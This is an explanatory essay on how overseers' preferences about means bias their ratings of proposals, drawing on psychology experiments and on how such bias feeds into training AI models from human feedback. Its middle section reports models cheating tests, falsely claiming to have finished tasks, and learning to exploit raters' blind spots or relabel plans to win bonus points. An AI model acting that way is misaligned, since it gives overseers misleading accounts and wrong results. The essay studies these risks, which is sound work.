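# Overseer bias in judging proposals and their results, and how to separate it from the stated goals

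## What an overseer judges and why bias in it matters

Overseer bias is a distortion in the judgement of whoever decides whether a plan or its result is good. The overseer can be one person, a panel, or an AI model that a developer uses as a judge. The overseer should judge a proposal by how well it achieves its stated goals. But a proposal also has means, which include how it works, who delivers the service and which method they use. An overseer who likes or dislikes the means may, without noticing, rate the results as better or worse than they are. This bias is an old problem in committees and public offices, and it has become a problem for AI safety because developers now turn judgements of this kind into training data.

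An overseer's rating can settle a decision, as when an official scores plans that an AI system drafted for a city and the city carries out the one with the top score. The rating can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method of this type, people rate a model's outputs, and the developer fits a scoring function to the ratings and then trains the model further towards outputs that score well. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the trained model's behaviour is what finally counts. A biased decision leaves the city with one bad plan, whereas a biased training signal can affect every plan the model drafts afterwards. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) objects to training AI systems on observed human behaviour at all, because the biases in that behaviour end up in the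 model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has made the human side of this process one of its research priorities. Its agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists odd prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of error in ratings. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls alignment "largely, a human problem". It points out that human judgement enters at every stage: people curate the data, state the preferences from which the model learns, audit the finished system and watch over it while it works. It names five bottlenecks in that supervision, starting with biased and context-sensitive judgement. The others are plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of checking work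 that exceeds one's own expertise. The paper argues for a research programme more than it reports findings, and it describes the psychology of these judgements as "strikingly under-examined".

### Two plans for elder care

Suppose a city wants its older residents to stay healthy and independent at home, and it asks an AI adviser for proposals. The adviser proposes one service run by a private contractor and another run by the city's own staff. A perfectly informed judge would score the contractor's plan 80 out of 100 on the stated goal and the city plan 74. The overseer prefers city-run services and adds 10 points to the city plan without noticing. The city plan wins by 84 to 80, and the residents get a service 6 points worse than the contractor's would have been.

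Three terms make up each rating:

*rating = goal score + attachment + noise*

The goal score is what the overseer was supposed to report. The attachment is 10 for the municipal plan and 0 for the contractor's. Noise is everything that changes from one reading to the next, such as the overseer being tired or skipping a page. It averages zero, and the scores of 84 and 80 leave it out. The worse plan wins whenever the attachment to it is larger than the gap in goal scores. In this case, an attachment of 5 points would not have changed the outcome, but one of 7 would have.

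The overseer sees two documents and produces two scores, but in real life nobody sees the 80 and the 74. AISI sets up its version of the problem similarly, assuming that an output has a true quality that someone could know in theory, even if the people rating it cannot see it yet.

### Why more ratings do not cure it

The usual remedy for unreliable judgement is to collect more judgements and average them, which reduces noise. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 12 points, the noise in the average of 25 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 12/√25, or 2.4 points, and with 100 ratings it falls to 1.2. Averaging does not reduce the effect of the attachment, which is a systematic error that shifts every rating in the same direction. If each of 100 ratings contains an extra 10 points, their average does too.

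If the noise is that large and follows a bell curve, the chance that the municipal plan ranks first is as follows.

| Ratings per plan | Chance that the worse plan wins, no attachment | Chance that the worse plan wins, attachment of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 25 | 4% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 99% |

With the attachment, collecting more ratings makes the wrong verdict nearly certain, rather than the right one as it would otherwise. A city that paid for a hundred ratings would still have good reason to trust the result.

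Averaging over different people works better only to the extent that their preferences differ. A panel split evenly between supporters and opponents of municipal provision could cancel out the error, but people from one department or profession probably share it. Standard training from human feedback doesn't distinguish between these cases. According to *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), it largely treats disagreement between raters as noise and averages it away. The paper's more basic objection is to preferences that do harm even when everyone shares them. In the elder-care case, unanimous scores wouldn't show that the raters were unbiased, because all of them could be adding the same 10 points.

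### What optimisation does with the error

Suppose the developer now trains the adviser on the overseer's ratings. Over many cities and plans, the overseer rates municipal schemes 10 points higher than equally good private ones, so the scoring function fitted to those ratings comes to include a bonus of about 10 points for municipal provision. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and replacing a contractor with city staff raises it whenever the loss on the stated goal is smaller than the bonus. The trained adviser will therefore give up as much as 9 points of residents' health and independence to offer the means that the overseer likes. It may also learn to describe a contractor's plan as "city-led", which might earn part of the bonus with no change to the service.

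This only requires a procedure that keeps what scored well. The adviser doesn't have to want high ratings or know that the overseer has a bias.

Searching for highly rated plans partly selects for the evaluator's errors. Suppose the adviser drafts many plans whose true goal scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the overseer's errors also follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, and are unrelated to the plans' quality. Half of the top-rated plan's lead over the average will then be error. That is about 5 points for the best-rated of ten drafts and about 11 for the best-rated of a thousand, which will have a rating near 93 and a true score near 81. The error is larger with a thousand drafts because the adviser has more errors to select from, even though the overseer is just as accurate.

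In this simple case the extra search still helps the city, because true quality rises along with the error. Once quality reaches its ceiling, the search stops helping, and any further rise in the ratings is error. A second reading of the winning plan will expose most of the error if it was noise, but not if it was attachment, because the same overseer will still like the plan just as much.

Irving and Askell raised this worry before the current generation of models, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They described training a system on people's answers to many questions about which action or outcome is better. They warned that such a system might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best. It could then give plausible wrong answers that exploit its judges' biases in complicated ways, which they distinguished from intentional deception. They had the same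 concern about debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. If the judge readily accepts whatever supports a bias, the systems could respond with even more biased arguments.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI systems that do safety research which people must then review, a case that has become practical. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies for a large one. Training on human approval makes the research look right to reviewers. Where approval and correctness differ, the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and continued training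 could make them increasingly hard to spot. Even setting aside the possibility that the AI is sabotaging the work, Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments that look compelling but are wrong.

They also describe a version of the averaging problem, in which ten papers each give some evidence that the next AI system is safe. Together, the papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but the evidence is far weaker than it looks if all ten rest on the same unexamined assumption. Reviewers who share a bias, or AI researchers trained against the same scoring function, produce this sort of dependence, and nobody can see it by checking the papers one at a time.

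Bowkis and colleagues accept much of the objection that human researchers also make systematic errors and that science has coped. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They were able to correct the error because physicists can test their hypotheses. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where tests are harder, and it may work worst of all for a judgement that a powerful system is safe to release, since the way to test that judgement is to release the system. Elder care lies in between. The city can count hospital admissions after two years, but it will have no record of how the other plan would have done.

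Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures on how models behave when given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that trained models sometimes pursue the appearance of success. They don't show that errors concentrate in reviewers' blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The claim about blind spots still rests on reasoning about selection rather than on observation, though that reasoning is hard to refute.

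### Where the ten points come from

A designer who wants to remove the 10 points has to know what they are. The first candidate is motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence in a way that leads to a conclusion one already wants. Most later work starts from the account that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task", and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion and use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and use the beliefs and methods that seem most likely to produce it.

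In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot build one they often give up the conclusion they wanted. Bias affects which evidence they use to build the justification. The overseer in the example remembers a contractor who went bankrupt and forgets the municipal home that an inspector closed. What the overseer remembers is accurate and the inferences from it are reasonable. But the overseer never notices that a different preference would have brought different memories to mind, and so keeps an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrows from earlier researchers. This is why the 10 points can enter the judgment unnoticed, and why an instruction to be fair may not remove them. In several of the studies Kunda reviewed, urging or paying people to be accurate left the bias in place.

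A person can hold both goals strongly at once. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, prefer this view to the idea that more of one means less of the other. An overseer's sincere wish to get the answer right is therefore no evidence that the rating is free of attachment. The paper follows the now common usage that reserves "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal dominates. Hutmacher and colleagues also think motivated reasoning probably grows stronger the more central an attitude is to a person's identity, so an overseer who has spent a career defending public services would be at more risk than one with a mild preference for them.

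The second candidate is a prior belief, something the overseer thought true before seeing the evidence. An overseer who has watched four contractors fail may expect a fifth to fail, and would expect it just as strongly even if they wanted the contractor to succeed. That expectation may be mistaken, or it may be knowledge that the adviser's plan left out. Kunda recounts that in the 1970s critics of research on motivated reasoning argued that prior beliefs could explain all of its results, and the dispute continues. Hutmacher and colleagues set out three open questions, one of which is how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivation or from some other process.

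The third possibility is that the 10 points are not an error. They may reflect a value judgement, which is about what is worth having rather than what will happen. The overseer may believe that elder care should be accountable to voters even if results are somewhat worse, and a city is entitled to that view. If the city had declared in advance that only municipal services may provide elder care, that would have been a limit, meaning a restriction on the means that the overseer holds for its own sake, and the contractor's plan would have been excluded before scoring. If the city had declared municipal provision a second goal worth 10 points, 84 to 80 would be the correct result, and the ratings would be the same as they are now.

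The main difficulty in correcting an overseer is that the same extra 10 points should be removed in one case, checked against the evidence in another, and respected in the last. The ratings alone cannot show which case applies, and a formal proof shows that behaviour alone does not separate a person's values from their errors. Irving and Askell suggest that the right answer is the one a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, as much time as they liked, and someone to point out their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. By that standard, the 10 points are a value if the overseer would still add them after seeing them written down, and an error if the overseer would be embarrassed and remove them.

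This definition is useful, but Kunda's work shows a weakness in using it as a procedure. An overseer who learns that their favoured plan lost by 80 to 74 on the stated goal has a new motive to decide that democratic accountability was worth 10 points all along, and will probably find good reasons for it. Those reasons would be much more credible if the overseer had written them down before either plan arrived.

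## How liking or disliking the means changes the reading of results

An overseer's dislike of contractors can bias a rating in several ways. The overseer may misread figures that favour the contractor, or read them correctly but then decide that they concern the less important goal. The overseer may also start to doubt that the problem was serious, or skip the analysis and report a general feeling about the plan. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these distortions separately, mostly in people judging public policy, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

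### Misreading the figures

The experiment closest to the elder-care example comes from Denmark, where city councils decide whether public staff or private firms deliver services such as schooling and care for the elderly. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues wrote to all 2,445 of the country's city councillors in November 2014, and 954 took part. Participants first answered three questions about public and private provision, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0, the strongest support for private provision, to 1, the strongest support for public provision.

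After some unrelated questions, each councillor saw a table about two suppliers, which the researchers said were fictitious, and had to say which one performed better. In the version about schools, one school had 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied parents, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% of its parents satisfied. (The researchers give the first school's rate as 75%, but their counts give 77%.) A reader who only glances at the table will probably pick the first school, because 107 is more than 47, and will have to compare proportions to notice the mistake. Other councillors judged two road maintenance suppliers in the same way.

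The researchers randomly varied whether each councillor saw the suppliers labelled as public and private or only as A and B, and which supplier had the better figures. In November 2016 they gave the same survey to 1,006 Danish citizens.

When the suppliers were labelled A and B, between 73% and 77% of the councillors in each group answered correctly, and their views on public provision made no significant difference. Those views made a large difference when the labels were "public" and "private". The table below gives the share of correct answers that the published regression results imply for people at the two ends of the scale.

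| Labelled supplier with the better figures | Councillors most in favour of private provision | Councillors most in favour of public provision | Citizens most in favour of private provision | Citizens most in favour of public provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% | 87% | 40% |
| Public school | 42% | 92% | 25% | 90% |
| Private road supplier | 89% | 38% | 72% | 42% |
| Public road supplier | 61% | 84% | 63% | 77% |

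Among councillors, the labels made a statistically significant difference in three of the four cases, all except the public road supplier (p = 0.118). Among citizens, the difference was significant for schools but not for roads, which are less of a political issue. The two samples did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the councillors' experience with this kind of information reduced the labels' effect.

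The percentages describe people with the most extreme views, and the effect on someone with moderate views would be smaller. But extreme views were not rare, since about a quarter of the councillors had the highest possible score for supporting public provision.

The labels also made some people more accurate. Councillors who favoured private provision identified the better private school 98% of the time, well above the rate for schools A and B. The usual explanation is that people check an answer they dislike and accept one they like. A supporter of private schools who glances at the table and sees that the public school has more satisfied parents looks again and finds the correct answer, while a supporter of public schools stops there. Baekgaard and colleagues did not observe this process and say their experiments were not designed to reveal it. If this explanation is right, an overseer's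 good record on proposals they like is weak evidence of how they will handle the others.

A majority vote, like averaging, can make judgments worse. Suppose a private road supplier did better than a public one, and nine councillors from the public end of the scale vote independently on which did better. If each has a 38% chance of being right, the majority will be right 23% of the time. If the labels were hidden and each councillor were right 75% of the time, the majority would be right 95% of the time.

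Attachment may not have caused all of this. Two of the three questions behind the score were about what people believed about results: whether private providers could do many public jobs better and more cheaply, and whether the public sector is best at providing public services. Only the other question, about outsourcing more services, was about what people wanted. So the score measures prior belief as well as liking. A councillor who had good reason to think that public schools were better might have used that knowledge despite the table.

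Baekgaard and colleagues accept they cannot rule this out, but think motivated reasoning is more likely because they had asked for a judgement on the information given. They add that the labels may have worked as a mental shortcut, and that survey respondents sometimes use a factual question to state an opinion. In any of these cases, a city that wants the best supplier gets the wrong answer, although the remedy may differ.

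### Whether more evidence or more skill helps

Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would outweigh the attachment, and tested this with a third table, on rehabilitation after surgery or injury. The councillors saw results for one, three or five kinds of treatment. One provider always succeeded with about 83% of patients and the other with about 75%, so the extra rows added more evidence for the same provider.

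The gap between the two groups grew with the number of rows. With one row, and the private provider ahead, 77% of councillors at the private end of the scale answered correctly, against 49% at the public end. With five rows, the shares were 92% and 42%. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the correct answer and found it more often. The drop among those who disliked it was not significant.

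This result is weaker than it first appears. The difference between one row of evidence and five was significant only when the private provider did better, and the citizens showed no such pattern. The safer conclusion is that extra evidence failed to reduce the bias, so giving an overseer more of it may not help.

Choosing overseers who are good with numbers may not prevent this bias either. Baekgaard and colleagues took their table from research on "motivated numeracy", the theory that people with more numerical skill use it selectively to protect their political views. Kahan, Peters and colleagues proposed the theory in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). They gave Americans the same type of table and told some that it concerned a skin cream and others that it concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The more numerate people did better on the skin cream version.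 On the handgun version, their advantage appeared mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided.

*No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) has since cast doubt on that conclusion. The claim that skill makes the bias worse is therefore too uncertain to design around. But neither side found that skill removes the bias. A numerate overseer should make fewer mistakes in general, and the rest may still favour the means they prefer.

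### Changing which goal matters

The Danish tables left little room for interpretation, because each supplier had one kind of result and one supplier was plainly better. Most real proposals are better in some respects and worse in others, so an overseer can favour a means they like without getting any facts wrong, by deciding that whatever it does well matters most.

Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Elected Officials Evaluate Performance?*, distinguish preferences about goals, such as good test scores, from preferences about governance, such as public provision. They argue that when results on two goals conflict, officials may keep their preference about governance and change the one about goals, because doing so relieves the discomfort of seeing the side they favour do badly. They call this goal reprioritisation. In their experiment, elected officials evaluated schools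 on test scores and pupils' well-being, and changed the priority they gave to each goal to fit their preference for public or private provision.

Four of the same researchers had described such an effect in a conference abstract. *Why Decision-Makers May Learn More From a Less Comprehensive Performance Measurement System*, by Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues, reported a survey experiment in which 988 Danish city councillors switched between criteria in ways that let them justify the conclusion they wanted.

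The elder-care plans show how little an overseer has to change. Suppose the stated goal has two parts, with the city giving health 60% of the weight and independence 40%. The contractor's plan scores 90 on health and 65 on independence, and the city plan scores 70 and 80. The totals are 80 and 74, as before.

| Weight on health | Contractor's plan | City plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 74 |
| 50% | 77.5 | 75 |
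| 40% | 75 | 76 |

If the overseer reads the documents and comes to feel that independence is what old people really want, and that health deserves a weight of 40%, the city plan wins by a point. That weight is reasonable. An analyst who assumed it was still 60% would see a 7-point bonus for the city plan, because the plan has gained that much on the contractor's.

Re-ranking the goals can change which plan comes out ahead only if each plan does better on at least one goal. If the contractor's plan were better on both health and independence, no weighting of the two would favour the city plan, and an overseer attached to the city plan would have to misread the evidence or bring in a new goal. Every extra measure in a report makes it more likely that the preferred plan does better on at least one, so the conference abstract recommends leaving out indicators that are not central to an organisation's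 mission. This has a drawback when the secondary goals are real ones. If the city stopped measuring independence, the overseer could no longer use it as an excuse, but the city would also not know whether residents were independent.

The evidence for re-ranking is narrower than the evidence for misreading, since it concerns schools and one pair of goals. Christensen and colleagues (2019) also published a two-page correction to their article, so anyone using its effect sizes should check them against the correction. People sometimes learn what they value by looking at concrete cases, and an official who sees how much pupils' well-being suffers for high test scores may change their mind for good reasons. So a single change of mind can't show bias, but the officials' changes of mind as a group do, because they depended on which sector benefited.

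### Doubting the problem

A person who dislikes a remedy can also avoid it by deciding that the problem is minor. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that this explains why American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. On their account, Republicans object mainly to the remedies usually discussed, taxes and regulation, rather than to the threat of a warmer climate. Those who oppose these remedies have a motive to doubt the science that seems to make them necessary.

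Campbell and Kay tested the idea in four studies, using both correlations and experiments. Three concerned Republicans and the environment. In the climate experiment, participants read about either government regulation or market-based remedies and then estimated how far temperatures would rise. Republicans gave estimates closer to the scientific one when the remedy was market-based. In another study, which covered only Republicans and air pollution, those most committed to free markets were especially likely to accept health warnings paired with a market-friendly response. In the fourth study, which was about crime, supporters of gun control played down the danger from violent intruders when the proposed remedy was to make guns easier to own.

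Popular accounts disagree about the size of the climate effect. Duke Today (2014), the news service of Campbell and Kay's university, reported that 22% of Republicans accepted the temperature estimate when the remedy was regulation, and 55% when it was the free market. A Bangor Daily News column, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), gave 17% and 64% as the shares who agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In Campbell and Kay's paper, the column's figures belong to a different measure that combines more than one belief. Duke Today also noted that the researchers called for larger samples.

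Because the researchers varied the remedy, a general distrust of climate science cannot explain why Republicans answered differently in the two groups. Another possible explanation is that Republican readers may trust a text's facts less when it recommends regulation because they think a political opponent wrote it. That would be a judgement about the source, which is sometimes sensible.

Other researchers later tested the same idea with COVID-19. In September 2020 they recruited 611 Americans and kept the 438 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Each person watched a one-minute video that emphasised either government regulation or market competition as the way to deal with the pandemic. Both videos ended with the same expert projection of 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. The participants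 then estimated the death toll themselves for both scenarios.

Conservatives and strong supporters of free markets made higher estimates after the market video than after the one about regulation. The choice of video did not significantly change liberals' estimates. Solution aversion predicts this pattern, but only two of the four possible tests came out as predicted. Political ideology made a difference only in the scenario where people followed the guidelines, and support for free markets only in the scenario where they did not. The participants were volunteers from an online platform, and the study took place a few weeks before a presidential election.

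In the experiment, liberals also became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines after the market video. Emergency authorisation relaxes government control, so they may simply have objected to a policy they associated with the market. They did not deny that the pandemic was dangerous, so this may not be the same effect on the other side of politics, although it looks similar.

The most recent work, *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), extends the idea to liked solutions as well as disliked ones. It paired issues on which the American left and right did not differ with a solution that one side favoured. In four experiments, the two sides then disagreed about how important the issue was. People played the problem down when they disliked the solution and exaggerated it when they liked the solution. One experiment linked the effect to the belief that one party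 can only gain if the other loses.

Disliking a proposed solution can change how large an overseer thinks the problem is, even if they had no fixed opinion on it before. Most people have no political view about how often old people fall at home, but an opponent of outsourcing may form one if the first proposal to prevent falls involves a private contractor. This can change a rating a lot, because a plan's value depends on how much harm there is to prevent. Suppose falls send 400 residents to hospital each year and the contractor's plan would prevent a quarter of these admissions, or 100. An overseer who decides the true number is nearer 200 will credit the plan with preventing 50, even if they fully accept that it would prevent a quarter.

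### Letting a feeling stand in for the analysis

In the cases so far, the overseer at least considers the figures, the goals or the problem. Under time pressure, people may instead infer the details of a thing from their general feeling about it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad.

The standard experiments, by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), started from a puzzle about technologies. Riskier technologies often have greater benefits, since people have little reason to put up with a dangerous technology that does nothing for them. Yet the technologies people consider beneficial also seem safe to them.

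In one experiment, people rated risks and benefits either at leisure or in a hurry. The inverse relation between the two ratings was stronger among those in a hurry, as one would expect if both came from a single feeling. In the other experiment, people read a short text that described either the risk or the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low, and gave no information about the other. People who learned that one was high tended to lower their estimate of the other.

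In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment and found the same pattern, which makes this one of the better-supported effects here. Part of the effect could still be reasonable inference. Someone who learns that a technology is safe may guess that competent people run it and that it probably works well too. The time-pressure experiment is harder to explain this way, because careful inference takes time and the link grew stronger when people had less of it.

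More time to review a proposal may reduce the bias that comes from liking the means, but it may not reduce motivated reasoning. A hurried overseer who likes city services may give the city plan high marks for cost, safety and speed without wanting any particular outcome, and more time with the documents might correct some of those marks. An overseer who is set on a city service may use the extra time to build a better case for it.

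### What the four distortions look like in ratings of AI proposals

None of these experiments used proposals from an AI system, so applying their results to an overseer who rates an AI adviser's plans takes some inference. Such an overseer often gives each plan a single score, where all four distortions appear as a few extra points for city services. A reader can tell them apart only if the overseer also records what the figures show, how much each goal counts, how serious the problem is, and how the plan does on each separate quality.

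An overseer who misreads results makes factual mistakes that somebody else can check. The overseer might write that the contractor did worse than the city service because it had more hospital admissions, when it had more only because it looked after more people. One such mistake means little, but if an overseer makes twelve in a year and eleven favour city staff, carelessness is a poor explanation. An adviser trained on these ratings could learn to report either totals or percentages, depending on which makes the city service look better, and every number in its proposals would still be correct.

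When an overseer re-ranks the goals, a fact-checker will find nothing wrong. The sign of re-ranking is that a goal's weight changes depending on which plan leads on it. For example, health counts for 60% when the city plan leads on health and 40% when the contractor's plan does, and the overseer gives a thoughtful explanation each time. This pattern is visible only across a series of decisions in which the city plan sometimes leads on one goal and sometimes on the other. The adviser may also learn to open each proposal with whichever goal makes the preferred provider look best.

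An overseer who doubts the problem will rate the same need differently depending on the proposed remedy. Falls at home seem urgent in a proposal to hire more city nurses and exaggerated in a proposal to pay a contractor. This bias may be hard to spot when both proposals arrive together, because the overseer can see an acceptable remedy and has no reason to deny the need. It should be easier to spot when proposals arrive one at a time, but training could hide it again. If proposals about falls keep scoring badly, the adviser will make fewer of them, and once nobody raises the problem, the ratings will no longer show it.

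When an overseer judges by feeling instead of analysis, scores that should be independent rise and fall together. An overseer who likes the city plan rates it higher on cost, safety and speed, even where the two documents are identical. Some plans are better in every respect, so the identical passages are the most useful place to check for bias. An adviser trained on such ratings can easily improve its scores by describing the plan more warmly. For example, a sentence about familiar faces from the town hall might raise the score for cost.

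## Fixing goals, limits and weights before seeing proposals

An overseer who decides what matters while reading the proposals can find a respectable reason for nearly any preference. The first safeguard is to decide what matters beforehand and write it down. Before the AI adviser's first draft arrives, a city that wants plans for elder care would do this in the following order.

1. List the goals, and give each one a measure. Independence is a goal, and the share of residents who still cook for themselves after a year is a measure of it.
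2. Declare the limits, which exclude a plan however well it scores.
3. Fix the two ends of each measure's scale and set the weights.
4. Date the record and give a copy to someone who will not judge the proposals.
5. Open the proposals, drop any that break a limit, and score the rest.

The main purpose of fixing goals, limits and weights first is to stop the overseer from re-ranking the goals to suit a favourite proposal. The record can also state how serious the city thinks the problem is, such as 400 hospital admissions a year from falls. This makes it harder for the overseer to play the problem down after seeing a remedy they dislike. Fixing these things early does little to stop an overseer from misreading a table.

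A written record is safer than memory. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) had people predict their scores on a hard anagram task, some before doing it and others only afterwards. The early predictions were further from the actual scores, presumably because the second group already knew how they had done. Those who predicted beforehand also changed their opinion of their verbal ability more.

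### Whether committing first works

In the best-known experiments on this subject, reported in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for police chief. Each applicant was either streetwise or formally educated, and either a man or a woman. The evaluators did not think that men and women with the same record differed in toughness or education, but they tended to rate a credential as more important to the job when a man had it. Those who did this most also thought of themselves as more objective. In a further experiment, when people committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

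Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) had already described the same behaviour in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*. In six studies, people made a biased choice and cited a more acceptable criterion to justify it.

The police chief result has not held up well. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, repeated the experiment with a large sample in *Creative destruction in science*. This time the male evaluators slightly favoured women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the female evaluators had no clear preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the outcome, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against women. The evaluators as a whole did not shift their criteria towards either sex, but those who considered themselves highly objective shifted theirs in favour of women.

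So some people's criteria may still follow their preferences, even though the preference itself has reversed. Some participants may also have guessed the study's purpose, since those who had taken part in a similar one before tended to favour women. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on committing to criteria first. That finding still rests on one small study from 2005, and a designer should not expect an effect of the same size.

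Ebersole ran a larger, more recent test in which participants read about studies comparing day care with care at home. Some studies assigned children to groups at random, and others matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method they trusted more before they learned what the studies had found. Their beliefs did not predict how they rated the evidence, while the other participants found fault with the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs.

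This is good evidence that committing first can restrain a prior belief, but weaker evidence that it can restrain a wish. Some participants' beliefs and wishes conflicted, because they thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. An earlier experiment had found that such people favour whichever method makes day care look harmless. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's data and found the opposite. These participants judged the studies by their beliefs rather than their wishes, so there was no wishful thinking for the commitment to remove. An overseer who badly wants city services to win may therefore be harder to restrain than Ebersole's participants were.

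People in that experiment also made a very specific commitment, because they chose between two named methods. A promise to prefer "sound evidence" would probably not have restrained anyone. Similarly, recording "quality" as a goal probably won't restrain a city that waits until the plans arrive to define it.

### Sorting objections to the means

Before the city can write down its limits, it has to know which of its objections are limits. An overseer may have several objections to private contractors and feel equally strongly about all of them. One question separates most of them: *would you still object if the results were equal and certain?*

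If the answer is no, the overseer is worried about results, and the objection is a prediction that someone can test. If the answer is yes, the overseer cares about the means themselves, and the next question is whether any improvement in results would be large enough to change the overseer's mind. If so, the objection is a further goal and needs a weight. If not, it is a limit.

| Objection to the contractor | Still an objection if results are equal and certain? | What the city records |
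|---|---|---|
| "They cut visits once they have the contract." | No | A prediction, to check against visit logs from other cities |
| "Voters should be able to dismiss whoever runs this." | Yes, unless the gain is large | A further goal, accountability, with a weight |
| "Nobody should profit from frail people." | Yes, whatever the gain | A limit: non-profit providers only |
| "The carers would lose their pensions." | Yes | A further goal, staff conditions, with a weight |

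The pensions objection is about a result that the city forgot to list as a goal. "Equal results" has to mean equal on the listed goals, and asking the question then also helps find missing goals.

Some people will not accept the question's premise. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, asked 49 people to act as a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. For each of twelve combinations of a possible harm and a possible benefit, participants ticked every statement they agreed with. They said the wheat was unacceptable even if it did no harm, the answer that marks a limit, in only 4% of cases. In 16% of cases they said it would be acceptable if they were certain of no harm, but that nobody could ever be certain. In 25% they said approval could lead down a slippery slope.

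The last two objections are predictions rather than limits. One is about how good the evidence can get, and the other is about what later officials will do. Both may be right, and a city can ask what evidence would settle them. The 4% figure suggests that many objections that sound absolute are about consequences, though the figure itself may not carry over to elder care, where people may care more about who does the work than they do about how a laboratory made a wheat plant.

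### Limits that hold and limits that give way

The sorting question depends on honest answers, and a false "yes" gives an overseer a lot of power. In the elder-care example, the overseer's attachment to city services added 10 points to a rating. If the overseer made that attachment a limit, it would exclude the rival plan even if that plan would have won by 40 points.

Psychologists have studied such absolute objections as "protected values", which people refuse to trade for any benefit. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these values come from rules about actions. People who hold them care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. For example, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. They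 object even when buying and not buying would have the same results, so by the sorting question they hold a real limit.

*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found another sign of sincerity. Describing the same environmental outcome as a gain or as a loss changed the choices of people with few protected values, but not of people with strong ones.

People state other protected values without thinking very hard. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as building a water system with lead pipes or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57% of cases, the students called the action unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make it acceptable, they did so for about half of their protected values, but withdrew only about a tenth of those values.

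In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants looked for counterexamples to half of the items on a list. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% among those items and stayed about the same among the rest (46% before, 47% after). Thinking hard about one limit did not make people reconsider the others, so a city should question each of its limits separately.

The wheat experiment also tested the limits by making the harm less likely. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

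| Chance of the harm | Approval, no protected value | Approval, protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

If no benefit can justify a harm, even a small risk of it should be unacceptable. Yet in an experiment by Baron and Leshner, people in many cases said that no benefit could justify a harm and still accepted a small risk of it. They may have treated one in ten million as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with these protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held", responded to the amount of harm as well as its probability.

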